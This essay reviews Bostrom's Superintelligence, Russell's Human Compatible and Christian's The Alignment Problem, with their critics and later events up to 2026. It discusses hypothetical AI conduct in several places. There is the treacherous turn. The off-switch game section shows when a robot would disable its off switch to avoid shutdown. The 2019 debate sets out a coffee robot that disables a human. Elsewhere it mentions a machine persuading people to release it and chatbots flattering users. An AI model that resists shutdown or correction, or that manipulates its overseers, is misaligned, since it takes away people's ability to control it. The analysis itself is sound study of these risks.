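Brundage reports two further doubts about how quickly machines could become superintelligent. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster, which weakens the link between effort and progress in Bostrom's formula. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who has since become one of the most prominent people warning about the technology, suggested that growing complexity might stall machines' progress. He noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Brundage thought that settling such disputes would take a rigorous theory of what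 intelligence is and how far it can be improved, and he was not confident that anyone would produce one.

### Nuclear war and engineered disease

Caspar Henderson, who reviewed the book in the *Guardian* in July 2014, reported that some of Bostrom's own colleagues considered nuclear war and future weapons based on biotechnology or nanotechnology greater threats to humanity than superintelligence. Their argument is clearly strong for nuclear war, since nuclear weapons already existed and superintelligence was still a conjecture.

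Bostrom had not overlooked those other dangers, which he had studied for years. His reply depends partly on the definition of existential risk. A nuclear war could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuilt, whereas a hostile superintelligence would not allow a recovery. He also distinguishes in the book between risks that continue as long as a situation lasts and risks that come with a single transition. A 0.1 per cent annual chance of nuclear war would add up to about 9.5 per cent over a century, and delaying superintelligence would only increase it. The danger of creating the first superintelligence comes once, and delay reduces it if people use the time to prepare. A superintelligence that turned out well might then help remove the other threats.

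This shows why a person could put AI first while thinking nuclear war more likely, but it doesn't establish that AI is the larger risk. Whether they should put AI first depends on how much worse extinction is than a catastrophe that kills most of humanity. Physicists and biologists know much more than Bostrom about bombs and viruses, but they have no special authority on that question.

### Ten years later

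A 2024 essay in Quillette, published ten years after the book, notes that OpenAI had already released two of the kinds of system Bostrom describes, an "oracle" that answers questions (ChatGPT) and "genies" that carry out actions (customised versions of ChatGPT). The essay still rejects his conclusion. It calls ChatGPT a "zombie librarian" that is useful but not an existential risk, and repeats AI researcher Yann LeCun's observation that cats outperform AI in many important respects.

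The essay's main criticism is that Bostrom anthropomorphizes AI. It argues that programmers have to put goals into software, and that a line of code labelled "goal" contains nothing like desire. This is close to Pinker's objection and has the same weakness. A chess program doesn't long to win, but it protects its queen because losing the queen usually makes winning less likely. Bostrom's argument requires only that kind of goal. The essay concedes that a machine without feelings could in theory destroy humanity while pursuing its own purpose, but asks how such a machine could value novelty or make "genuine creative discoveries". On this view, feeling is part of evaluating things, which is a large part of intelligence.

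*Quillette* also uses history to argue against the idea that whoever gets far enough ahead will take over. In 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not conquer the world. The essay adds that somebody like Genghis Khan might have done so in the same position. This supports Bostrom's argument that when one party has an overwhelming lead, the outcome depends on what that party wants.

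In *Book Review* (April 2026), the technology blogger Terence Eden called *Superintelligence* excellent and compared many of Bostrom's predictions with what had happened since. Bostrom had thought that Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was beating the world's best players by 2016. Eden counted this as a successful prediction, though progress was faster than Bostrom expected. Bostrom had also suggested that investors would bid up the price of computing hardware as more of it went to running digital minds, and Eden said this had happened. Another danger in the book was that a question-answering machine might manipulate its users' psychology. Eden saw an early form of this in the flattery of current chatbots, but he blamed their makers and did not attribute any motive to the machines.

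Eden thought Bostrom was wrong to expect that an AI able to understand language as well as an adult would also be able to do everything else human intelligence can do, or be very close to it. Eden wrote that computers could now mostly interpret ordinary language, but general intelligence had not followed, and art and science had not sped up.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the doubts about ability

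The part of Eden's objection about science held for about seven months, until Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account, in which he says that he chose the setting and the two ideas to combine, and then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of constructions the proof needed, was enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

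The checking was unusually thorough. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports his own check at the University of Waterloo. He found that all 175,187 files passed and that the results depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean, the language of the proof.

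Few people had expected this so soon. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. He cautions that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected it somewhat earlier than those dates.

The proof is hard to reconcile with the *Quillette* argument about creativity. Either Claude made a major discovery without feelings, or it has feelings and the essay was wrong about what silicon can do. In both cases, a lack of creativity no longer looks like protection against the unfeeling superintelligence imagined in the essay. In 2015 Gordon could see no clear path from machine learning to human-level thought, but such systems have since gone much further than he expected. His worry about governing the motives of machines that nobody understands has become more pressing.

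Some scientists have responded by changing the test. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the announcement, that AI still lacks genuine creativity because no AI has thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström had said at a seminar in September 2025 that he would bet on AI to solve the problem.

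Williams suggests that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Hanson's objection has held up better than the doubts about creativity. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI, his employer's rival, announced on 6 October, and ends less than six weeks later. Two months before the proof, OpenAI solved another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, while Alpöge and a colleague were working on a competing solution. Companies overtaking one another and building on one another's results look much more like the world Hanson described than like a single project getting far ahead of all the others. But Bostrom's prediction is about what happens after machines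 contribute more than people to their own improvement, so a few months of rivalry in mathematics cannot rule it out.

### Why the proof does not test the argument about goals

The proof was symbolically important because Bostrom had used the same problem to show how a narrow goal could end in catastrophe. The example may have originated with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*. Nothing terrible happened, but that doesn't necessarily mean Bostrom was wrong about goals.

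A harmless proof is only weak evidence against Bostrom's argument about goals, because both sides would have predicted it. Suppose a reader gives the argument an even chance of being right. A model with as little power as Claude might finish the job harmlessly 98 times in 100 if Bostrom is right, and 99.9 times in 100 if he is wrong. After hearing that nothing bad happened, the reader should lower the chance that he is right from 50 per cent to about 49.5. These figures are invented, but any two rates so close together would change the reader's estimate almost as little.

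The proof doesn't confirm the argument either. Yudkowsky compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He reasoned, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. That claim is about ability, so it makes the question of goals more urgent but doesn't answer it.

Nobody had to trust Claude's startling suggestion in mathematics, because a program could check every step of the finished proof. Eden had recommended much the same attitude, "trust but verify", in reply to Bostrom's view that people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible. Alignment is different from mathematics in this respect, because nobody has a program that can inspect an AI and certify that its goals are the ones its makers intended.

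A better test would give a capable system a long-term goal and an opportunity to gain resources or avoid being switched off, without suggesting that it should do either. Taking the opportunity would count in Bostrom's favour, while not taking it would give Pinker some support, although Bostrom could again appeal to the treacherous turn.

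## Human Compatible (2019): its argument, converts and critics

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that people cannot fully write down the right goals for an AI, a problem that arises before anyone can check whether the AI has them. He wants engineers to stop trying and instead build machines that never assume they already know what people want and have to find out.

### The trouble with fixed objectives

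Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, such as winning at Go or earning as much reward as possible, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that other fields use much the same method. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses and economists maximise welfare. Some scientists in those fields may wonder why the method has not caused a disaster in their own work.

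Russell argues that earlier machines caused little trouble because they were weak and mostly stayed in laboratories, where somebody could switch them off. He expects trouble when a very capable machine acts on the wider world with an incomplete objective. He compares this to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food and his family.

He gave a modern version to the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2020 interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. In his example, a machine's only objective is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level, and the simplest method is to get rid of the people who produce it. Each rule the owners add leaves other methods open. If they forbid killing, for example, the machine could run a social-media campaign for decades to persuade people not to have children.

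Russell thinks this is already happening on a smaller scale. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of the book, he blames social-media algorithms that maximise clicks for manipulating users' preferences and damaging democracy. This example is weaker than he makes it sound. In *Book Review: Human Compatible*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2020) cited research in which social media did not increase support for right-wing populism, and other studies suggesting that YouTube's recommendations might even make viewers less radical.

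Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, answered differently in a 2019 public exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because the company had changed the objective after finding it was wrong. Russell was right that Facebook had chosen a bad objective, but LeCun's example also showed that the company could replace it. That might not be possible with a machine that could resist.

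Russell's argument relies on fewer assumptions than *Superintelligence*, the earlier case for worrying about such machines. It does not depend on a sudden leap in intelligence or a single project taking over the world. As Alexander noted, Russell mainly has to show that machines will eventually become cleverer than people if the technology keeps advancing, and that this might be dangerous.

### Three principles

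Russell proposes three principles for the people who design AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" includes commands, requests and doing nothing. The third principle builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell pioneered in 1998, in which a machine infers a person's goals from their actions.

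Given the carbon dioxide problem, a machine built on these principles would know that people wanted less of the gas but might be unsure whether they also wanted to stay alive. Since killing everyone might be a terrible mistake, it would have a reason to ask before acting. Russell stresses that nobody would have to program the asking as a separate rule, because it follows from the machine's objective and its uncertainty.

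A common objection is that people disagree about values, so somebody would have to decide whose values to install. Russell replies in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in alignment research plans to install a single universal set. The machine would learn what different people want. This only partly answers the objection, because the machine still has to choose when two people want incompatible things, which Russell lists among the unsolved problems.

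Learning even one person's preferences is hard. In an example of Russell's that Alexander retells, a robot's owner values paperclips at 80 cents each at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays, but the robot has excellent evidence that she values them at 80 cents. If it never considered that the value might depend on the day, no amount of evidence would let it learn this. But if it considered every possibility, it might learn only what she wanted at 12.08 one January morning while standing in her bedroom.

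People also make mistakes. If someone loses a game of chess, a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational might conclude that they wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs a good account of how human thinking goes wrong, which psychologists are still working out.

### The off-switch game

Russell and three colleagues had already published some of the mathematics behind his proposal in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In the game, a robot aims to benefit a human but does not know whether its plan will do so. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

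Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −12. The human knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a value of −12. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12, or 1.2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. So the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. The difference of 4.8 is the expected harm that the human prevents.

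Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. Because the human's choice gives the robot information, they compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

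If a robot with a fixed objective is certain that the plan is worth +10, however, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a tiny chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worse than acting. The robot then has a reason to disable the switch, even without any fear of death. Russell's slogan for this is "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### What the result depends on

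The proof assumes that the robot's aim is to benefit the human. That is the hardest thing to arrange in practice, and a machine with some other aim could still make a treacherous turn. The game shows why a machine with the right kind of objective would accept correction, but not how to give a machine that objective or check that it has it.

The human must also be a reasonably good judge. Suppose she makes the wrong choice some fraction *e* of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10.8*e*, so the robot should wait unless she is wrong more than about 44 per cent of the time. The more confident the robot is that the plan is good, the more accurate she must be for waiting to be worthwhile. If the robot were 99 per cent sure, it should wait only if she were wrong less than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

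A machine is sometimes right to overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But a very capable machine might come to see adults the same way. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance designers would have to strike between a robot that is too sure of itself, and so has less reason to defer to an irrational human, and one that is too unsure to be much use. In the original paper's simulations, making a robot defer reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for anyone hoping to build a machine that can do almost anything.

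The game also makes the human the robot's only source of information. Suppose the human in the example above is wrong 5 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth 5.46. If the robot could find out for itself whether the plan was good, without error or loss of value, it could get the full 6 by disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* raises a similar worry, that a machine might work out how a person would respond to everything, update its estimate of what that person wants, and then stop accepting correction.

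When Carroll asked whether such machines would become more certain over time, Russell said this need not be a problem. A machine that knows what its owner will say doesn't have to ask, just as Jeeves, the butler in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, anticipates what Bertie Wooster needs. Russell said a machine that reasons this way becomes certain only when it is right, provided it began by considering every preference a human might have, which he admitted is "a tall order". He also thinks complete certainty is unlikely, because people don't know all their own preferences. For example, he couldn't say whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to be near, because he had never tried it.

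Carroll asked whether anyone had run such programs, and Russell said they had, "in tiny little worlds". In these simulations, the human sometimes steers the robot away from a pit, and the robot sometimes asks permission. The results are encouraging, but a simulated human on a grid is much easier to understand than a real one.

### Leslie, Dihal and the question of priorities

Two leading science periodicals reviewed *Human Compatible*, both using reviewers who study AI from a humanities perspective. *Nature*'s reviewer was David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London. *Physics Today*'s was Kanta Dihal, who led a Cambridge project on different cultures' stories about AI and was co-editing a history of such stories. Both were well qualified to discuss AI's place in society, but their reviews are evidence of what physicists and biologists read about the book, not of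 what those scientists thought of it.

Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, was hostile. He thought Russell's account of intelligence was inconsistent and too narrow, because it reduced intelligence to choosing effective means to an end. This definition, in his view, led Russell into absurd examples, including a domestic robot that roasts the family cat to feed a hungry child and a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. He wrote, "One struggles to identify any intelligence here."

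Russell had used the orthogonality thesis to answer a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

This disagreement is partly just about the meaning of the word "intelligence", which Bostrom also used in a narrow sense, and partly about what such machines will be like. Leslie's complaint has some force against the cat example, because a present-day chatbot can easily explain why the family would be horrified. That makes a mistake out of pure ignorance less plausible, but a machine that knows what people want may still not act on it.

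Dihal liked the book much more. In her Physics Today review, she calls it one of the clearest explanations of the ideas behind AI and praises Russell's humour. She found his definition of intelligence confusing, but the sentence she quotes is his definition of a *beneficial* machine, one whose actions are likely to achieve our objectives. He defines an intelligent machine as one whose actions are likely to achieve its own objectives, and the book's central proposal is to aim for beneficial machines instead.

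Her main objection was that too many people were writing about superintelligence when existing AI was already causing injustice, threatening privacy and using large amounts of electricity. She considered climate change and world war much greater dangers to the next generation. She also wished Russell had said more about useful applications such as weather forecasting. Sceptics and activists could agree that a few brilliant people should study superintelligence, she wrote, but she would emphasise "a few".

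Russell used an analogy to answer people who thought the danger too distant. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. The analogy shows that a distant danger can deserve attention now, but not how much attention, which was Dihal's question. An asteroid with a known impact date is also a much better-defined threat than a machine that nobody has designed.

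Hanson pressed that last point in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared Russell's warning to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, much too early to do anything useful. He also noted that Russell wants the whole field to give up fixed objectives and rebuild its methods, which is far more than asking for the attention of a few bright people. Hanson did not think Russell had come close to justifying such a large and expensive change.

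Hanson was right that Russell was asking for a lot. Readers who thought Russell wanted only a small research programme were mistaken, though he encouraged the mistake by quoting Alexander's joke that sceptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" to start on the problem.

Hanson also objected to Russell's worry that a robot which cared only about its owner would find endless legal ways to take advantage of everyone else, such as jumping queues. He replied that everyone else would have robots too, and those robots would watch for cheating. That seems reasonable for queues, but it is less reassuring if all the robots share a design fault.

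### Mitchell, Zador and whether cleverness brings good sense

Melanie Mitchell, a fellow computer scientist then at Portland State University, criticised Russell in a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. She argued that human intelligence is a closely integrated whole, and that emotions, desires and even some apparently irrational biases may be part of what makes people generally intelligent. If so, nobody will be able to build a superhuman mind and then insert a goal into it. A generally intelligent machine’s goals would develop along with its other qualities as it took part in human society, and common sense and social judgement would restrain it. She admitted she could not prove this.

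She also doubted that one machine could combine the flexibility of human thought with the speed and precision of a computer. She quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer could add fast. He answered "perhaps not", because people can't use the rapid processing in their neurons to add up a grocery bill.

In his interview with Carroll, Russell named Mitchell and Pinker among those who believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine would naturally benefit people. He saw no reason why it should, and asked why it would not decide to benefit Antarctic krill instead, since they far outnumber humans. This is a good reply to the view that intelligence alone produces kindness to humans, but it misses part of Mitchell's argument. She expected machines to acquire human values because they would develop within human culture, and krill have no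 such culture. Her argument is weaker in moving from acquiring human values to benefiting people, because some people who grow up within human culture learn its values thoroughly and still do great harm.

Mitchell opened her essay with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which requires a robot to protect its own existence. Russell's principles contain no such law. He told 80,000 Hours, in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, that a machine that exists to satisfy human preferences doesn't need one, because it already has a reason to stay in working order as long as people want it to.

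The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, criticized Russell's ideas from outside AI, although he was not reviewing the book. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and LeCun made much the same case as Pinker about the drive to dominate. Russell replied in the 2019 debate with a small mathematical model of instrumental convergence. In the model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has a slight chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

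Zador accepted the mathematics but disputed its relevance. He compared Russell's solution to satisfying X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, a correct answer that few people would choose. In a real kitchen, he argued, attacking humans would be risky because they would fight back. He agreed that aligning machines with human values was important and unsolved, but he thought killer robots distracted people from more serious problems.

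By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about how much risk to accept than about the argument. Yoshua Bengio, who was mediating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the alignment problem, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant human extinction, a reasonable person could agree with Russell while thinking disaster unlikely.

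Pinker had also argued that advanced societies have a "culture of safety" that will deal with any serious risks. Russell answered that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when such a culture works, it is because people point out what could go wrong. The two discussed the subject at length in June 2020, in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*.

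### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

Both Russell and his critics expected AI to advance much more slowly than it did. In 2019 Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, centuries is no longer a serious estimate. The proof also counts against her doubt about combining flexibility with precision, because Claude's part in it required both.

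Russell wrote in the book that his timeline was about eighty years. In 2020 he told Carroll that he expected seriously risky AI nearer the end of the century than the middle, later than most AI researchers did. In 2022 he called it "overly optimistic" to think that more data or computing power would be enough to reach general-purpose AI. He also predicted that the field would move back from deep learning towards systems built on logic and probability. ChatGPT came out later that year, and deep learning has dominated AI since.

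These mistakes affect the arguments differently. Critics who said there was plenty of time have lost one of their main reasons for not worrying. Hanson's review also looks weaker, because he wanted to wait until engineers had a concrete idea of what advanced systems would be like, and they now have working examples to study. Russell's diagnosis does not depend on his timeline, and shorter timelines make it more urgent. But they weaken his remedy, because he had hoped to have decades to rebuild AI on new foundations. His principles require systems to be built around explicit uncertainty about what humans prefer, and the leading systems of 2026 are not.

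### What readers said the book did to them

Pearl's is still the clearest statement of a changed mind. In advance praise reproduced by the bookseller IberLibro, he writes that *Human Compatible* "made me a convert to Russell's concerns" about controlling superintelligent machines. But Pearl is an AI researcher, not an outside scientist. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, which let machines reason with uncertain evidence.

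Bengio, another Turing Award winner, called the book "Essential reading if you care about our future" in its advance praise, and he said during the debate with LeCun that he liked Russell's approach. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he describes a more limited influence than those remarks suggest. He writes that reading the book before publication made him more aware of a possible existential risk. He understood the argument intellectually, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course and that the danger lay in the distant future.

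ChatGPT, followed by GPT-4, changed Yoshua Bengio's mind. At first he looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed an open letter calling for caution and began to read more about AI safety. By January 2026 he was working on AI without hidden goals at LawZero, which he had founded, and he told Fortune (2026) that he was very confident such AI could be built.

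Bengio already knew Russell's argument when AI systems made it seem urgent, so the book may still have helped him see the implications of ChatGPT sooner. But he doesn't say so, and by his own account the book made little difference to his work for more than three years.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called *Human Compatible* the most important book he had read in quite some time, and said that it offered a "novel solution and a reason for hope". He didn't say what he believed beforehand, so it's unclear whether the book changed his mind. His praise for the solution is still interesting because he knew a great deal about its weakest point. Russell wants machines to infer people's preferences from their behavior, and Kahneman's research showed how odd those preferences can be. People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending, rather than by the total pleasure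 and pain. Russell discussed this research with Carroll and said that science was a long way from understanding human preferences.

Robin Lovelace, a transport planning researcher, is a less famous reader, but his account is in some ways more informative because no publisher had asked him for a quotation. Lovelace (2021), in *Human compatible book review*, says it was the first book he had read on the subject and that it "greatly enhanced" his understanding. He was already interested when he picked it up, having first come across Russell's ideas in a *Guardian* podcast in October 2019.

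Lovelace related the book to his own work, which is helping to develop software for planning cycle networks. As far as he knows, the software can only do good, but he says he is open to the possibility that his work has unintended consequences. He particularly liked the idea of a machine that proceeds cautiously and checks when it is uncertain, because even very intelligent people change what they want. But he was not completely reassured. He thought that even if engineers followed Russell's principles to the letter, a rogue researcher might ignore them, or a superintelligent machine might persuade people to release it from their control.

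This is good evidence that an outside scientist learned something from the book. It is weaker evidence that the book changed his mind, because Lovelace doesn't say he had previously dismissed the danger and reports no change to his software.

Carroll similarly told Russell that he had really enjoyed the book and was "completely on your side" in thinking that AI has no natural tendency to benefit humans. He didn't say whether he had thought so before reading it. He pressed Russell several times to describe how a superintelligent machine would actually hurt people. Russell was reluctant to rely on any one story, because listeners would propose a rule against it. Many physicists would probably ask the same question, and they may find Russell's answer frustrating even if they accept his reason for it.

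### Does it help to be an authority on AI?

Alexander, who already took the risk seriously, thought the book was important partly because Russell was a "more domain-relevant expert" than Bostrom, a philosopher. He could imagine his mother agreeing with most of the book because a famous professor had written it. The people who praised it in advance seem to have agreed that the author mattered. At least eight of the thirteen quotations that IberLibro reproduces mention Russell's standing in AI, including one from the astronomer Martin Rees, who found it "especially welcome" that a leading authority had written such a balanced account.

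Pearl is more explicit. Right after calling himself a convert, he writes, "Unlike outside alarmists and futurists, Russell is a leading authority on AI." He doesn't name Bostrom or say that he had read him, but he clearly thought it mattered that the warning came from inside the field. But Pearl worked in AI too, and Russell suspected that many AI researchers dismissed the risk out of tribalism, because they saw any mention of it as an attack on their work. If Russell was right, a respected colleague could persuade them more easily than a philosopher could. That advantage wouldn't apply to scientists outside AI, such as botanists, who have no such loyalty to the field.

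Pearl may also have found the argument convincing regardless of who made it. He had spent much of his career on machines that reason about uncertain facts, and Russell's proposal to make them uncertain about their objectives as well was a natural extension of that work.

Scientists outside AI who wanted to defer to an authority had several to choose from in the autumn of 2019. Russell's book was on sale, Mitchell was disagreeing with him in the *New York Times*, and LeCun had just done so in *Scientific American*. Russell's standing did not win over Leslie or Dihal. It probably persuaded some people to open the book, but they also found a less alarming tone than Bostrom's, more examples from everyday life and a proposed solution. An experiment could separate the influence of the author's standing from that of the content by giving scientists the same chapter attributed to either a philosopher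 or an AI professor.

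## The Alignment Problem (2020): present-day failures as the way in

Christian worked as a reporter, and much of *The Alignment Problem* describes failures that researchers had already seen. He lacked Russell's standing in AI and proposed no grand remedy. He told Wiblin and Harris that when he began full-time work on the book in 2016, two earlier books had already raised the alarm: *Superintelligence* about long-term risks, and *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, about the harm that algorithms were already doing. Christian wanted to write about the people who were responding to those warnings.

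He also suspected that both alarms were about the same problem. A formula with six inputs that recommends whether to parole a prisoner has little in common with a language model containing 100 billion adjustable numbers, but in both cases people want the machine to do what they mean. About half the people he talked to agreed with him. Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, was an early supporter. He had co-written a 2016 paper that turned abstract worries about AI safety into problems that machine-learning researchers could start working on.

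Christian arranged the book's three parts to show that connection. "Prophecy" is about systems that make predictions, "Agency" is about systems that learn by seeking rewards, and "Normativity" is about attempts to teach machines what people value. He mostly leaves out his own opinion about catastrophe. He reports that a growing number of people in AI think carelessness could be "literally how the world will end", but a reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, who was already worried about such an outcome, couldn't tell how serious Christian himself thought the threat was.

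### Three gaps between instruction and intention

The best-known case in "Prophecy" concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals in Pittsburgh could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. It was the most accurate model the team tested. His colleague Richard Ambrosino used the same data to train a simpler model, which produced rules a person could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were at low risk and could go home.

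Doctors explained the rule at the next group meeting. They considered asthma so dangerous for pneumonia patients that they sent asthmatics straight to hospital, often to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. In an invented example, 8 in 100 asthmatics die with intensive care and 10 in 100 other patients die with ordinary care, but 25 in 100 asthmatics would have died at home. The model had learned the asthmatics' death rate with intensive care, when the hospital needed to know their death rate without it. Christian stresses that the correlation was real and that acting on it could have killed people.

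Caruana realised that his neural network must have learned the same rule, although nobody could see it there. He argued against using the network. About twenty years later, with better tools for reading such models, he found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 look beneficial to patients.

In "Agency", an experiment by David Ackley and Michael Littman bears more directly on powerful AI than the funniest example, the Danish bicycle that rode in circles. Ackley and Littman simulated a world of creatures that could eat, hide, reproduce and be eaten. Each creature inherited a reward function, a set of numbers for how much it liked food, disliked predators and so on, and spent its life learning to get more of what it liked. Its offspring inherited the same numbers with small random changes. The researchers ran the simulation for seven million steps.

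Creatures that liked trees tended to survive, because trees hid them from predators. But as they aged they became so good at staying near trees that they never left, and starved. Ackley called this "tree senility". Evolution never removed it because it began only after the creatures had reproduced. In the passages of Christian's book that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reproduces in his summary, the moral is that the reward function was ideal for these creatures as long as they weren't too good at maximising it. No programmer had specified a love of trees, so the mismatch was between what the creatures inherited and what would have kept them alive.

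"Normativity" deals with the obvious response, which is to let the machine work out the goal by watching people. Russell's proposal depends on this, and Christian points out that it assumes the person being watched knows what they want and is doing the right things to get it. This isn't true of somebody addicted to a drug. A machine that takes the addict's behaviour at face value will infer that they want more of the drug and fetch it. Alexander Chestnut, an economics graduate who reviewed the book in 2024 for a labour journal at Hofstra University, singled out this case.

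A designer could tell the machine about addiction, but then the machine has to decide when to disregard what a person does. Christian gave Wiblin and Harris an example in which disregarding a person's action would be right. A driver reaching for a drink accidentally presses the button that turns off the autopilot, and the car, sensing no hands on the wheel, keeps driving. The same reasoning would be alarming if the driver had meant to take over.

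Christian also expects most digital helpers to serve both their owner and the company that made them, like "butlers who are paid on commission". He suggests a law that would let people see and change any model of their preferences, so that a recovering alcoholic, for example, could stop advertisements for drink. The Bayesian Investor reviewer doubted this would work, because a model simple enough for users to edit would probably predict their preferences less accurately.

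### Reviews, a prize and a college reading

*Nature* called the book "meticulously researched and superbly written", according to Christian's website. The journal's reviewer, Virginia Dignum, is a computer scientist who specialises in responsible AI, so her approval is weak evidence of how scientists in other fields received it.

The psychiatrist Declan Grabb reviewed Christian's book for the *Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law* in June 2024. He thought it did "an exceptional job" of summarising the history of AI and the efforts to align it. The lessons he drew were for forensic psychiatrists, who work with courts. He wrote that they need to recognise bias in programs that influence sentencing or treatment, and should decide how much explanation to demand before trusting a program that recommends committing a patient to hospital. He also thought they should ask how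 AI systems that act more independently will deal with people who are suicidal or homicidal. He does not discuss human extinction.

Grabb later joined the Safety Systems team at OpenAI, where he works on the effects of language models on mental health. OpenAI's *AI in Clinical Mental Health*, which describes his background, mentions earlier AI research at Stanford and doesn't credit Christian, so the move isn't clear evidence that the book changed his career.

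Readers in other professions also applied the book to their own work. In the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025), Major Benjamin Zeskind, a US Army lawyer, reads the book as a warning about autonomous weapons, a subject Christian barely touches. He argues convincingly that machines that learn from rewards have to fail many times first, and that a failure by a weapon that attacks from the air could kill civilians. He adds that data from one war may be a poor guide to the next. Chestnut tried to work out which school of labour economics Christian belonged to.

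Ben Wolfson comes closer to being a scientist outside AI. Stanford HAI's *Reboot Alignment Problem ft. Brian Christian* lists his affiliation as the National Cancer Institute. In *The Alignment Problem ft. Brian Christian*, written for a 2021 event on making AI "more ethical and humane", he called the book essential reading for anyone "even vaguely interested" in machine learning, but he doesn't say that he used to think differently about any danger.

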